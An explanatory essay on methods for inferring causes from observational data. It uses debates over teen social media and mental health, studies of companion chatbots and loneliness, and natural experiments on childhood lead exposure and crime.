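The most politically influential trend graphs of recent years concern teenagers. In *The Anxious Generation* (2024), the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt argues that a phone-based childhood replaced a play-based one between about 2010 and 2015. *Panic First, Evidence Later* (Grimes and Ohakpougwu, 2026), a summary of criticisms of the book, reports that Haidt considers this the main reason why anxiety, depression, self-harm and suicide became more common among teenagers, especially girls. A graph of national averages over time has the same weakness as a comparison of towns, because it can't show that the teenagers who spent the most time on their phones were the ones who became depressed.

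Two series that both rise will correlate even more easily than two that rise and fall, with no need to choose a lag. The psychologist Ferguson (2026), in *The Kids Are All Right Online*, objects that graphs of such series often cover a conveniently short period, and that trends rise and fall without any clear cause, as American teenage suicides did in the 1990s. Ferguson also argues that people decided girls were more vulnerable to social media only after seeing that girls' mental health had worsened, and would have said the same of boys if boys' mental health had worsened instead.

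Ferguson reports survey data showing that distress among young Australians has fallen sharply since 2022 and is approaching its 2012 level, although phone and social media use has stayed high. The fall began well before Australia banned social media for under-16s in December 2025. Andrew Leigh, a member of parliament who supports the ban, had cited the same survey as evidence for it. In *New CDC Data Shows Remarkable Improvements in Youth Mental Health* (2026), Ferguson notes that a graph based on government data shows suicidal thoughts and attempts among young people in the United States at historic lows.

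A fall in distress is no easier to interpret than a rise, because either can have several causes, so Ferguson goes too far in concluding that the social media explanation "makes no sense". Suppose 20% of teenagers were distressed before smartphones, phones added 5 percentage points, and the pandemic temporarily added another 8. The rate would peak at 33% and then fall to 25%, even though phones were still doing as much harm as before. A return to 20% would be harder for Haidt to explain, though some unrelated improvement could still have offset the effect of phones. The Australian figures are therefore evidence against the claim that phones were the main cause, but much weaker evidence against the claim that they do some harm.

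Another common criticism is that social media's measured effects on individuals are very small. In the earlier calculation, a shift of 0.1 SD raised the share of people above a threshold from 5% to 6.1%. A harm of that size would matter, but it could explain a rise of only about a fifth, not a doubling.

Grimes and Ohakpougwu also list the objection that international data don't fit Haidt's account, and Ferguson suggests that some countries never had a youth mental health crisis. Smartphones reached most rich countries within a few years of each other, so a country where they spread but distress didn't rise would count against Haidt's account. A defender could answer that phones do more damage where children have fewer social ties, but would need to identify those countries before looking at the data on distress.

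Haidt has evidence besides graphs. Techdirt's *The Kids Are (Mostly) Alright* (2026), a hostile commentary, describes an article of his called "Seven Lines of Evidence Against Social Media". A national trend also can't show what happens to individual teenagers. Dolan's *Scientists expected social media to link to teen depression and anxiety alike* (2026) reports on a five-year study of more than 11,000 American adolescents, which suggests that compulsive social media use and depressive symptoms can reinforce each other in mid-adolescence, especially among girls. This could be true even while national depression rates fall.

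### What a national trend could show about chatbots

Distress among young Australians began to fall in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, but the timing alone doesn't show that chatbots helped them. Most countries were also ending their pandemic restrictions around then, and many teenagers were seeing their friends regularly again.

A survey of 10,000 teenagers a year could detect a 0.1 SD shift in average loneliness, since the standard error of the difference between two years would be about 0.014 SD. But national averages also move for other reasons. If they drift at random by about 0.05 SD a year, the typical drift over four years is 0.1 SD, as large as that shift. National averages also dilute harms that affect only users. If 30% of teenagers used companion chatbots and became 0.1 SD lonelier as a result, the national average would rise by only 0.03 SD.

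A national trend can still be evidence against extreme claims. If someone predicts that chatbots will double teenage depression within three years, but the rate stays flat, either the prediction was wrong or something else halved depression at the same time.

### When aggregate evidence is informative

Aggregate data are much more useful when exposure changes at different times or by different amounts in different places. According to Nevin, American cities of over a million people had about twice as much lead in the air in the 1960s as cities of 250,000 to a million. In 1985–1994, murder rates averaged 33 per 100,000 in the larger cities and 21 in the smaller ones. By 2000–2002, after leaded petrol had gone, both rates were about 15. A nationwide economic change wouldn't obviously produce that pattern, but the rise and decline of the crack trade might, because it was concentrated in big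 cities. Jessica Wolpaw Reyes used similar differences between US states to study lead and crime.

Comparing birth cohorts provides another check. If lead harms young children, cleaner petrol should reduce crime among the youngest offenders first. Nevin reports that in 1994 the arrest rate for violent crime was 29% higher at age 16 than at age 22, but in 2001 it was 12% lower. The 22-year-olds of 2001 were born before petrol lead fell in the early 1980s, and the 16-year-olds were born afterwards. Extra police officers or better computers would probably have affected arrests at both ages.

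Lower crime among Americans born after the early 1970s could also have causes other than lead. The economists John Donohue and Steven Levitt proposed that legal abortion reduced crime by reducing the number of unwanted children, which would produce the same pattern. But Nevin points out that Britain legalised abortion before the United States did, and its violent crime still rose in the 1990s. British petrol lead fell only in the mid-1980s, so lead fits the British timing better. Comparing cohorts across several countries can separate explanations that would look the same in one country, again assuming that the police records are reliable.

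To use this approach for chatbots, researchers would have to say in advance which ages they expect to be affected. If children who write with an assistant never learn to write well alone, those who started school after 2022 should write worse than earlier cohorts did at the same age, and the gap should appear first where children adopted assistants first. Adults who had already learned to write should change much less. If chatbots instead displace time with friends, every age group might change at once, and comparing birth cohorts would help little. A researcher who chooses the age group after seeing the results will nearly always find one that got worse. Ferguson sees much the same mistake in the explanations of why social media harmed girls.

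## Studies that follow the same people over time

A cohort study measures the same people repeatedly, so researchers can check whether the children with the most lead in their blood were the ones who later committed crimes. A graph of national lead levels and crime rates can't show this. *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA* points out that following individuals avoids the ecological fallacy, the mistake of inferring things about individuals from group data. Cohort studies are still subject to confounding and reverse causation, and some participants always drop out.

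### Two lead cohorts

In Cincinnati, researchers recruited pregnant women between 1979 and 1984 at four clinics in poor neighbourhoods with a lot of old, lead-contaminated housing. They tested the mothers' blood during pregnancy and the children's blood every few months until the age of six and a half. *Association of Prenatal and Childhood Blood Lead Concentrations with Criminal Arrests* (Wright, Dietrich and colleagues, 2008) compares these lead levels with county records of arrests after the age of 18. There was enough data on 250 of the original 376 children. Those 250 had 800 arrests between them, including 108 for violent offences. The table gives the rate ratio for each extra 5 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood, with 95% confidence intervals.

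| Blood lead | All arrests | Violent arrests |
|---|---|---|
| Mother's, in pregnancy | 1.40 (1.07–1.85) | 1.34 (0.88–2.03) |
| Child's, average over early childhood | 1.07 (0.88–1.29) | 1.30 (1.03–1.64) |
| Child's, at about age six | 1.27 (1.03–1.57) | 1.48 (1.15–1.89) |

A ratio of 1.48 means a 48% higher arrest rate. The ratios multiply, so a child with 15 micrograms at age six would have 1.48², or 2.2, times the violent arrest rate of a child with 5. Wright and colleagues adjusted all six figures for the child's sex, the mother's IQ and education, and the family's socioeconomic score, but not for the child's own IQ, because lead may raise crime partly by lowering IQ.

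The figures for age six are probably somewhat too high. Wright and colleagues chose that age because a preliminary analysis showed a stronger association with arrests at six than at other ages, and picking the strongest result tends to exaggerate an effect. A later analysis of the same cohort, summarised in the review *The association between lead exposure and crime*, gave a ratio of 1.15 for prenatal lead and adult arrests. For violent arrests the ratio was 1.17, but the confidence interval included 1, which would mean no effect.

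Confounding is the more serious worry. Nearly all the families were poor, which reduces the problem because the comparison was mostly among poor children. But Wright and colleagues acknowledge that the families in the most dilapidated houses may still have been worse off than their neighbours in ways that a single socioeconomic score misses. Those families may also have lived on streets where the police made more arrests.

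A study in Dunedin, New Zealand, avoided this problem because rich and poor children there had similar amounts of lead in their blood, much of it from car exhaust. Amber Beckley's team studied 553 people born in 1972–73 whose blood was tested at age 11 (summarised in Duke University, 2017). They averaged 11 micrograms per decilitre, not far below the Cincinnati children's early-childhood average of 13.4. By age 38, 28% had a criminal conviction, but lead levels predicted convictions only slightly better than chance. The link was weaker for violent crime than for non-violent crime, and weaker for repeat offenders than for people with one conviction. If lead damaged impulse control, stronger links with violent and repeat offending would be more likely.

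If lead had a large effect on crime wherever children absorbed it, the Dunedin study should have found it. The simplest explanation for the contrast is that poverty accounted for some of the association in Cincinnati. But the studies also differed in other ways. The Cincinnati children's blood lead peaked at 21 months and had halved by age six and a half. If most of the damage happens around the peak, Dunedin's single test at age 11 is an imprecise measure of the exposure that mattered, and imprecise measurement usually makes an association look weaker. Researchers at Duke University consider the test a reasonable approximation of exposure up to that age, but warn that the findings may not hold where lead is concentrated in disadvantaged communities. Lead might do more harm to children who have less help with school or behaviour.

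"Slightly better than chance" is also a misleading standard for a diffuse harm. In Dunedin, a randomly chosen person with a conviction had more childhood lead than a randomly chosen person without one 58% of the time. Assuming normal distributions, that is a gap of 0.29 SD in blood lead. This gap is too small to predict whether a given person will be convicted, but it is large enough to matter across a population if lead caused it. Only 53 people had a violent conviction, so for violent crime the study had an 80% chance of detecting a gap only if it was about 0.4 SD or more. Dunedin is good evidence against lead as a dominant cause of crime, but much weaker evidence against a small effect.

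In a third cohort, studied by David Fergusson and also discussed in *Did the elimination of lead from petrol reduce crime in the USA*, the link between lead and self-reported crime disappeared after adjustment for whether people had completed school. This could mean that lead doesn't cause crime, or that it causes crime by making children do badly at school, in which case the adjustment hid the effect.

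### Estimating the effect of unmeasured confounders

Researchers can't adjust for something they never measured, but they can estimate how much it might matter. Crawfurd, Todd and colleagues (2023), in *How Much Would Reducing Lead Exposure Improve Children's Learning*, do this for lead and test scores, using a method from the economist Emily Oster. The idea is that if adjusting for important measured confounders hardly changes an estimate, unmeasured ones of similar importance probably wouldn't change it much either. The corrected estimate is

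b* = b₁ − δ(b₀ − b₁)(Rmax − R₁)/(R₁ − R₀)

where b₀ and b₁ are the estimates before and after adjustment, and R₀ and R₁ are the shares of variation in test scores that the two models explain. Rmax is the share that a model with every confounder would explain. The last term, δ, is how strongly the unmeasured confounders are related to lead compared with the measured ones. Crawfurd and colleagues follow the usual convention of setting δ to 1 and Rmax to 1.3 times R₁.

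Suppose adjustment changes the estimate from −0.20 to −0.17 SD and raises the explained share from 5% to 25%. Rmax is then 32.5%, and the corrected estimate is −0.16. If Rmax is instead 100%, meaning a complete model could explain all the variation in test scores, the corrected estimate is only −0.06. The result depends heavily on the choice of Rmax, which nobody can check with the same data.

Only six estimates, from five studies, included enough information for this calculation. On average, the measured confounders reduced the association by 14%, and measured and unmeasured confounders together reduced it by 33%. The remaining two-thirds of the association could be an effect of lead. But across all 47 studies in the review, those that did not adjust for parents' education or IQ found associations about twice as large as those that did. Other differences between the studies may explain some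 of that gap, but the gap is still a reason to doubt that 14% is typical.

*New Data on Causal Effects of Lead on Learning in Developing Countries* (Center for Global Development) explains that the team interpreted the link between lead and learning as causal partly because lead harms animals in experiments and there is a clear biological mechanism for the harm. Researchers studying chatbots have neither kind of evidence, so they depend more on statistical adjustment.

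### Which came first, the loneliness or the chatbot?

In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (2026), Folk and Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries for 12 months. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased social chatbot use predicted increased loneliness. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

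Both findings could be true, since someone might feel more isolated without losing their sense of having friends. The measures could also differ in how well they detect change. If scores on the broader measure barely changed in a year, there was little change for chatbot use to predict. Folk and Dunn describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* adds that all the findings rely on self-reports.

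The usual tool for questions about direction is a cross-lagged model. In its basic form, it consists of two equations:

loneliness₂ = a × loneliness₁ + b × use₁ + error

use₂ = c × use₁ + d × loneliness₁ + error

The subscripts refer to the first and second surveys. If b is positive, heavier users became lonelier than people who started out equally lonely and used chatbots less. If d is positive, lonelier people increased their use more than less lonely people who started with the same level of use.

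The phrase "started out equally lonely" is the weak point, because questionnaires measure loneliness imperfectly. Suppose chatbots have no effect, everyone's true loneliness stays the same, and its correlation with chatbot use is 0.3. If only 60% of the variation in survey answers reflects true loneliness, the estimate of b will still be about 0.10, because heavy users were lonelier at the start than their answers showed. With a questionnaire that is 90% reliable, the false effect shrinks to 0.03. A single question is usually less reliable than a long questionnaire, so an effect that appears only with a single question needs extra scrutiny.

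### Changes within a person

A more recent version, the random-intercept cross-lagged model, splits each person's score into a personal average and a deviation from it, and applies the two equations to the deviations. If a boy normally spends two hours a day on social media and one year spends three, the model tests whether he is more anxious than usual the following year. It doesn't compare him with a girl who always spends five hours. Stable differences in family background or personality therefore can't confound the result, but a change such as a parent's illness still can.

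Researchers at the University of Manchester used this model in a study that surveyed 25,600 pupils every autumn from 2021 to 2023, when the pupils were roughly 12 to 15. According to Platformer's *What a big study of teens says about social media* (2026), neither more time on social media nor more gaming predicted more emotional difficulties a year later. This held for boys and girls, and for active and passive social media use. The sample was diverse, and large enough that a lack of participants is unlikely to explain the null result.

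A *Guardian* headline presented the study as showing that time on social media doesn't increase teenagers' mental health problems. Platformer objects that harm could appear and fade between two autumn surveys, and the researchers say their design can't rule out shorter-term effects. Teenagers also misjudge their own screen time, and total hours don't distinguish chatting with friends from watching videos that promote eating disorders. The average effect could be close to zero even if a minority suffered a lot.

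Separating each person's average from their deviations is a problem for detecting slow harms. A girl who spends four hours a day on social media at all three surveys contributes almost nothing to the estimate. If those four hours make her steadily unhappier than she would otherwise be, the model treats that unhappiness as part of her personal average. The model is therefore least informative about steady exposure over many years, which is what researchers most want to understand for both social media and chatbots.

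Two of the Manchester researchers, Qiqi Cheng and Neil Humphrey, wrote afterwards that banning social media for under-16s was unlikely to affect teenagers' mental health in the long term. As Platformer rightly noted, this goes beyond their data. A teenager who cuts down alone may miss what friends are doing online, but a ban changes what all the friends do. Because of this interference, one person changing their use could have a very different effect from everyone changing together.

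Other cohorts have produced different results from the Manchester study. *Does Social Media Use at One Time Predict Teen Depression*, a review in Jonathan Haidt's newsletter After Babel, describes a 2025 study by Nagata and colleagues that used the same type of model on American children aged about 9 to 13. When a child's social media use rose above its usual level, depressive symptoms were higher a year later (coefficients of 0.07 and 0.09 in successive years). Earlier depressive symptoms did not predict more social media use. The American children were younger than the British pupils, which might explain the difference, but nobody has shown that it does.

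The review also reanalyses a study that critics of Haidt often cite. Heffer and colleagues followed 597 Canadian pupils for a year and found that depression predicted later social media use among girls (0.131), but not the reverse. Among boys, the estimate for social media predicting depression was slightly larger (0.145), and its confidence interval started at exactly zero. After Babel reasonably argues that a result so close to the cut-off for statistical significance isn't evidence of no effect. But it also lists Grund and Luciana's study among those that found social media use predicted later depression, although by its own account that study tested only whether earlier problems predicted later screen time.

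### Character.AI users a year later

*Living with AI Companions* is the most detailed of these studies of companion chatbots. Between September 2024 and September 2025, researchers surveyed 1,182 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to fictional characters, mentors and romantic partners. About a year later, they surveyed 439 of them again. Heavy use tended to persist, and people who used chatbots more intensively at the first survey later used them more for companionship (0.32) and confided in them more (0.28).

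The researchers then tested whether use at the first survey predicted well-being at the second, adjusting for earlier well-being and later use. The direct estimates were all −0.03 or −0.04, and none was statistically significant. For intensity of use, however, the reported p-value implies a 95% interval from roughly −0.12 to +0.06, so the study can't rule out effects large enough to matter if millions of people use chatbots.

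The study's main claim is that heavier chatbot use is indirectly associated with lower well-being, through less time spent with other people in person. The researchers used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an association passes through an intermediate step. Heavier chatbot use at the second survey was associated with less time with others (−0.17), and more time with others was associated with higher well-being (about 0.14). Multiplying the two gives a statistically significant indirect effect of about −0.02 SD. The researchers interpret this as consistent with chatbots displacing human contact.

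But they measured in-person contact only at the second survey, along with later chatbot use and later well-being. A student who became depressed between the surveys might stop seeing friends, feel worse and talk to a chatbot more, which would produce all three associations even if the chatbot had no effect. Adjusting for well-being a year earlier can't rule this out, because the depression began later. To test the proposed order, researchers would need at least three surveys, with chatbot use measured first, then contact with friends, then well-being. Even that wouldn't prove the mechanism, since something else could reduce both contact and well-being.

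Drop-out is another weakness, because 63% of the original participants didn't return. Most of them had left Prolific, the website that recruited them for paid surveys, so they probably weren't reacting to this survey. But those who returned differed from the original sample, with single people making up 52% of the group instead of 41%. If chatbots lowered the well-being of one user in ten by one SD and had no effect on the rest, the average drop would be 0.10 SD. If half of the harmed users left the study and everyone else stayed, the average drop among those who remained would be only 0.05 SD.

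The researchers tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, which uses data from the first survey to estimate each person's chance of returning, then adds a term based on that chance to the analysis of well-being. The correction works best with a variable that affects whether people return but has no other connection with their well-being. The researchers included the number of surveys each person had previously completed on Prolific, which is a reasonable candidate. But if people left because their mental health collapsed after the first survey, the correction could easily miss that.

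About half of the participants had already used Character.AI for more than a year when the study began. Any harm from their first few months would already have lowered their well-being scores in the first survey, so adjusting for those scores would remove that harm from the estimate. The study also had no group of people who had never used companion chatbots.

### Imitating a trial

Target trial emulation can avoid some of these problems. Researchers first describe the randomised trial they would run if they could, then imitate it as closely as possible with observational data. Parikh and colleagues recommend the approach and outline a study of chatbot use and new depression in teenagers. The table shows how it might work for daily use of a companion chatbot.

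| | Ideal trial | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Ages 13–17, no previous depression and no regular chatbot use | The same, based on health records, a questionnaire and app logs |
| Exposure | Random assignment to daily chatbot use or none for 12 months | Teenagers who start daily use in a given month and similar teenagers who don't |
| Outcome | A new depressive episode within 12 months | The same |
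| Confounders | Balanced on average by random assignment | Earlier mental health, family income, social media use and friendships |

Parikh and colleagues would count a new episode if a clinician diagnosed one or if a teenager scored at least 11 on the PHQ-A, a questionnaire about depressive symptoms. The restriction to new users is a standard addition. Without it, the study would start after those who felt worse had already quit, leaving the people who liked chatbots enough to keep using them.

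To adjust for confounders, researchers can estimate each teenager's chance of starting to use a chatbot and give more weight to those whose choice was unlikely given their circumstances. For example, 40% of 1,000 isolated teenagers might start using one, compared with 10% of 4,000 others. Suppose that over the next year, 20% of the isolated teenagers and 5% of the others become depressed, whether or not they use a chatbot. Without adjustment, the depression rate would be 12.5% among users and 7.1% among non-users, although the chatbot has no effect. Weighting each isolated user by 1/0.4 and each of the other users by 1/0.1 makes the users resemble all 5,000 teenagers. After the corresponding correction for non-users, both rates are 8%.

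Results also depend on when researchers decide who counts as a user. Suppose 1,000 teenagers start using a chatbot and 1,000 similar ones don't, and 100 in each group become depressed. If half of the depressed users then stop using the chatbot, a researcher who defines users as people who kept going for all 12 months will count 50 cases among 950 users (5.3%) and 150 among 1,050 non-users (14.3%). A chatbot with no effect on depression would appear to prevent almost two-thirds of cases. To avoid this error, researchers can classify everyone by what they did at the start, as in an intention-to-treat analysis.

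If many teenagers switch, that approach makes any effect look smaller because the two groups become more alike. To estimate the effect of sustained use, researchers have to update the weights every month. A teenager's mood in April may result from chatbot use in March and also influence use in May. Ordinary adjustment for April's mood would therefore remove part of the effect, while ignoring it would leave confounding. Monthly weights can handle both problems if the researchers have measured everything that affects both mood and use.

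The study would also have to be large. If chatbots raised every user's symptoms by 0.1 standard deviations, a depression rate of 8% would become about 9.6%. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take roughly 4,900 teenagers in each group, and more after weighting. Comparing average symptom scores would take only about 1,600 per group, but wouldn't show how many teenagers became clinically depressed.

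Emulation removes design errors, but the chatbot may still change during the study. The method also can't balance the groups on anything the researchers didn't measure, such as a secret break-up just before a teenager first opened the app.

### Negative controls and siblings

The Australian study of airborne lead used fraud as a negative control, a comparison in which the true effect should be about zero. The best negative controls share the suspected confounder with the outcome being studied. For chatbots, hay fever would be easy to use but not very good, because lonely teenagers don't obviously get more of it. A study could find no link between chatbot use and hay fever and still be seriously confounded by loneliness.

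Loneliness in the year before someone first used a chatbot is a better choice, because the chatbot can't have caused it. Suppose new users are 0.10 SD lonelier than non-users after a year. If, after the same adjustments, they were already 0.08 SD lonelier in the year before they started, most of the later gap was probably there already. Subtracting the earlier gap from the later one leaves 0.02 SD, assuming the earlier gap would have stayed the same without the chatbot. Researchers can also test whether chatbot use in one year predicts loneliness the year before. If it does, the cause must be confounding or reverse causation.

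Lead is harder to check in this way because it might affect many outcomes. In Cincinnati, prenatal lead was associated with non-violent arrests too, with a rate ratio of 1.40. Poverty could be confounding this association, or lead could raise non-violent crime by harming children's schooling.

Sibling comparisons control for confounders that a family shares. If one sister uses a companion chatbot every day and is lonelier than her sister who doesn't, differences in parental income or neighbourhood can't easily explain the gap. But the comparison doesn't control for differences between the sisters themselves. The one who uses the chatbot may have started because she already had fewer friends.

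Comparing siblings also magnifies measurement error, because it discards the exposure they have in common. If 80% of the variation in a measure of chatbot use is real and siblings' scores correlate at 0.6, only half of the variation in the difference between their scores is real, because (0.8 − 0.6)/(1 − 0.6) = 0.5. A true effect of 0.10 SD would then appear as about 0.05 SD. If a sibling who uses a chatbot stops talking to one who doesn't, both may become lonelier, and the comparison will miss the harm they share.

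## Natural experiments on lead

A natural experiment can account for confounders even if nobody measured them. Something outside the researchers' control must change some people's exposure, for a reason unrelated to how those people would otherwise have turned out. Brookings' *New evidence that lead exposure increases crime* describes economists looking for events or policies that split similar children into comparable groups.

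The credibility of such a study depends on why exposure differed. Poor families often live beside busy roads because housing there is cheap, so a simple comparison of children near and far from traffic can't separate the effects of lead from those of poverty. But in 1975, regular leaded petrol contained 1.85 grams of lead per gallon in Nebraska and 2.30 in Mississippi, a difference that no parent or state governor chose and that arose largely from how oil companies made and distributed the petrol.

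### Petrol lead in American states

Those petrol figures come from *Environmental Policy as Social Policy?* (Reyes, 2007), the first study to use a natural experiment to test the lead-crime hypothesis. Federal rules made oil companies cut the lead in petrol, and its average lead content fell by 72% between 1970 and 1980. It fell further in some states than in others, depending on pipelines, the age of local cars and drivers' taste for premium petrol, which contained more lead.

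Difference-in-differences compares the change in a more exposed group with the change over the same period in a less exposed one. Reyes identified the third of states where petrol lead fell most in the 1970s and the third where it fell least, then compared their crime rates two decades later.

| Change in crime, 1985–2002 | Violent crime | Property crime | Murder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest fall in lead | −26.8% | −40.9% | −46.3% |
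| Smallest fall in lead | +0.9% | −20.5% | −29.3% |
| Difference (percentage points) | −27.7 | −20.4 | −17.0 |

The subtraction removes any permanent difference between the two groups of states, and anything that changed crime equally in both, such as a national recession. The remaining difference is the effect of lead only if crime would otherwise have changed by the same percentage in both groups, which is called the parallel-trends assumption. Researchers can't observe what would have happened otherwise, so they check whether crime changed similarly in both groups before the change in lead exposure could have affected it. The first children to benefit from cleaner petrol reached 17 in about 1990. Reyes found that the differences between the groups before then were mostly insignificant and in no consistent direction.

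Property crime fell 20 points more in the states with the largest fall in lead, even though Reyes's more detailed analysis found no effect of lead on property crime. Some other difference between the two groups of states probably explains this, and it may have reduced violence too. For example, the groups differed significantly in their numbers of police and prisoners. Reyes claims only "mild support" from this comparison.

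The detailed analysis covers every state and Washington, D.C., in each year from 1985 to 2002. For each state and year, Reyes estimated how much lead people of offending age had been exposed to as small children, using census data to account for those who had moved from another state. After adjustment for police, prisons, unemployment, abortion and other factors, 10% more childhood lead exposure was associated with about 8% more violent crime (95% confidence interval roughly zero to 16%). For murder, the estimate was about 4% and could easily be due to chance.

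Parallel trends is the weakest assumption here as well. When Reyes let each state follow its own straight-line trend, the estimate for violent crime fell from 8% to 2%, with an interval from −12% to +17%. Reyes argues that this adjustment leaves too little variation, and the width of the interval supports that. But the wide interval also means that the data can't distinguish an effect of lead from a state's own drift. Aizer and Currie (2017), in *Lead and Juvenile Delinquency*, give California as an example of this danger, because it cut petrol lead early, legalised abortion early and saw crack cocaine come and go early. However, California alone doesn't drive the result, since the estimate rises to 9% without it.

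Reyes also relied on the police records that Lauritsen and colleagues distrust. Comparing states corrects for changes in recording that happened everywhere at once, but not for changes that some police forces adopted sooner than others.

### Lead pipes and the distance to a refinery

*Lead exposure and violent crime in the early twentieth century* (Feigenbaum and Muller, 2016) compared homicide rates from 1921 to 1936 in 545 American cities, 303 of which had used at least some lead water pipes in 1897. After adjustment for region, population and other characteristics, homicide rates were 24% higher in the cities with lead pipes.

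City officials liked lead pipes because they lasted and bent easily around obstacles, and few people understood the dangers. In most of these cities, rich and poor drank the same water, so poverty within a city confounds the comparison less than it did in Cincinnati. But bigger cities were more likely to choose lead, and they may have differed in other ways that nobody recorded.

To get around this, Feigenbaum and Muller used an instrumental variable, an outside source of variation that changes exposure and affects the outcome in no other way. Their instrument was each city's distance by rail from the nearest lead refinery. Pipes were expensive to transport, and every extra 100 miles reduced the chance that a city used lead by about 10 percentage points. In its simplest form, the calculation is a division:

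effect of pipes on homicide = effect of distance on homicide ÷ effect of distance on pipe use

By this method, lead pipes multiplied the homicide rate by about 2.8. That is an effect of 1.02 on the logarithmic scale that Feigenbaum and Muller used, which implies that being 100 miles closer to a refinery raised homicide by about 0.10, or roughly 10%. The method divides this increase by 0.10, which makes any error in it ten times as large. If being 100 miles closer raised homicide by 5% for some reason unrelated to pipes, the pipes would actually have multiplied the homicide rate by 1.7.

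The weakest assumption, known as the exclusion restriction, is therefore that distance mattered only through the pipes. Fumes from a refinery might have poisoned children directly, so Feigenbaum and Muller repeated the analysis without cities within ten miles of one, and the multiplier was still 2.6. They also adjusted for latitude and longitude, but the country had only 14 lead smelters and refineries, so distance from the nearest one could still reflect regional differences in violence. Feigenbaum and Muller treat 2.8 as an upper bound and think the true effect lies between it and the 24% difference. The 24% may be too low, partly because they had to count cities with a mixture of lead and iron pipes as lead cities.

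Acidic water dissolves more lead, which allowed a further test. In cities with lead pipes, a fall in pH from 7 to 6 was associated with about 10% more homicides, as expected. In cities with iron pipes, the same fall was associated with about 15% fewer homicides, when it should have made no difference. Feigenbaum and Muller know of no explanation for this. More than half of the contrast between the two kinds of city comes from that unexplained result, so the acidity test adds little evidence.

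They also looked at about 30 other causes of death. Cities with lead pipes didn't have more deaths from tuberculosis or typhoid, which poverty would have increased. They did have more from cirrhosis and infant diarrhoea, which earlier research had linked to lead. But they also had more deaths from scarlet fever and influenza, and fewer from cancer, strokes and circulatory disease. Chance alone would usually produce only one or two such unexpected differences. The excess for scarlet fever was 17%, not far below the 24% for homicide. Scarlet fever and influenza spread from person to person, so the cities with lead pipes may have been more crowded than the adjustments allowed for.

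### Busy roads in Rhode Island

Rhode Island tests most small children for lead. Aizer and Currie linked the test results of individual children born between 1990 and 2004 to their school and detention records. The children's average blood lead level was only 3.8 micrograms per decilitre, about a quarter of the American average in the late 1970s.

Lead from exhaust had built up in the soil beside busy roads, and it gradually washed or blew away after petrol became unleaded. Among children born in 1990, those living within 50 metres of heavy traffic had clearly more lead in their blood than others in the same neighbourhood, but the gap had nearly disappeared among those born in 2004. Aizer and Currie used the combination of traffic and birth year as their instrument to test whether behaviour improved most where roadside lead fell most.

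The published version, *Lead and Juvenile Delinquency* (2019), covers 125,000 children. For boys, each extra microgram of lead per decilitre of blood raised the probability of suspension from school by 6% and of detention by 57%. The second figure is so large partly because detention is rare. If 1.8% of boys would otherwise spend time in detention, a 57% increase takes that to 2.8%.

The size of the estimate still depends heavily on the method. In the 2017 version, an ordinary regression on boys with several blood tests gave an increase of 0.35 percentage points in detention per microgram. Using one of a boy's tests as an instrument for the others, which corrects for random errors in the tests, raised this to 0.56 points. Using traffic as the instrument raised it to 1.3 points. Random error is a good explanation for the first increase, since a laboratory's result can be wrong by 4 micrograms,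 more than the average child's level, and still meet the federal standard. Random error can't explain the second increase, because the repeated tests had already corrected for it.

Aizer and Currie suggest that the traffic method measures the effect on the most vulnerable children. An instrument does measure the effect only for people whose exposure it changes, in this case those living near busy roads. Alternatively, something else may have improved near those roads in the same years, such as the level of other pollutants from exhaust. The assumption that nothing else improved is the one most open to doubt. Aizer and Currie found no particular improvement near traffic in birth weight, which is sensitive to air pollution, and the mix of families living there stayed much the same. Both findings count against the alternative, although pollution could affect a ten-year-old's behaviour without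 affecting a newborn's weight.

### A cut-off in Charlotte and moss in Sweden

In Charlotte, North Carolina, a child qualified for help after two consecutive blood tests showed lead above 10 micrograms per decilitre. Billings and Schnepel (2018), in *Life after Lead*, compared these children with others whose first test was above 10 but whose second was just below it. Blood tests have errors, so chance partly determined which group a child fell into, which makes the comparison more credible.

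In Billings and Schnepel's study, the children with slightly more lead received help and did better. The study found that this help could largely reverse the bad outcomes that earlier studies had associated with lead. It included removing lead from the home, medical and nutritional assessments, and referrals for public assistance. Better food or more money might improve a child's behaviour regardless of the lead in their blood. Higney and colleagues describe the study as finding that lead increases crime, but that would follow only if the help worked by reducing the children's exposure to lead.

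The comparison also depends on the two groups being otherwise alike. Some parents may have reacted to the first test by cleaning their homes, which would have lowered the second result. If those were the more attentive parents, the children who did not get help had an advantage, and the comparison understates the benefit of the help.

Sweden provides the largest sample. In *Understanding How Low Levels of Early Lead Exposure Affect Children's Life Trajectories* (2020), Grönqvist, Nilsson and Robling followed 800,000 children through the phase-out of leaded petrol. They estimated exposure from lead in local moss, which absorbs it from the air, and compared children born in different years and neighbourhoods. An earlier version, *Early lead exposure and outcomes in adulthood* (2017), lists the administrative records they combined, which cover schooling, crime, earnings and skills.

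Lower lead exposure improved outcomes, especially for boys. Much of the effect on crime came through traits such as conscientiousness and disruptive behaviour. According to VerBruggen, the researchers found no significant effect on cognitive skills at age 18. If lead does increase crime, these results make weak self-control a more likely route than the loss of IQ that Nevin emphasised.

The Swedish study is credible only if the neighbourhoods where lead fell fastest were not improving for other reasons. Those neighbourhoods probably had the most traffic, and they may have changed in many other ways. Moss measures a neighbourhood's exposure, so it misses differences between children on the same street.

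### What the five studies measure

The results don't fit on a single scale, because the studies cover different doses and outcomes.

| Place | Lead exposure | Outcome | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US states | Adults' average childhood blood lead fell from about 18 to 10 µg/dL between 1992 and 2002 | Violent crime in police records | About 8% higher for 10% more lead |
| US cities | Very high, through drinking water | Homicide deaths | 24% higher with lead pipes, or at most 2.8 times as high |
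| Rhode Island | Average of 3.8 µg/dL | Boys' suspension and detention | 6% and 57% higher per µg/dL |
| Charlotte | Above 10 µg/dL on the first test | Antisocial behaviour and school performance | Better for children who qualified for help |
| Sweden | Neighbourhood averages below 10 µg/dL | Criminal convictions, schooling and earnings | Better with less lead, mainly above certain levels |

Suspension and detention also depend on how schools and courts react. Aizer and Currie warn that poor children may receive harsher punishment for the same behaviour.

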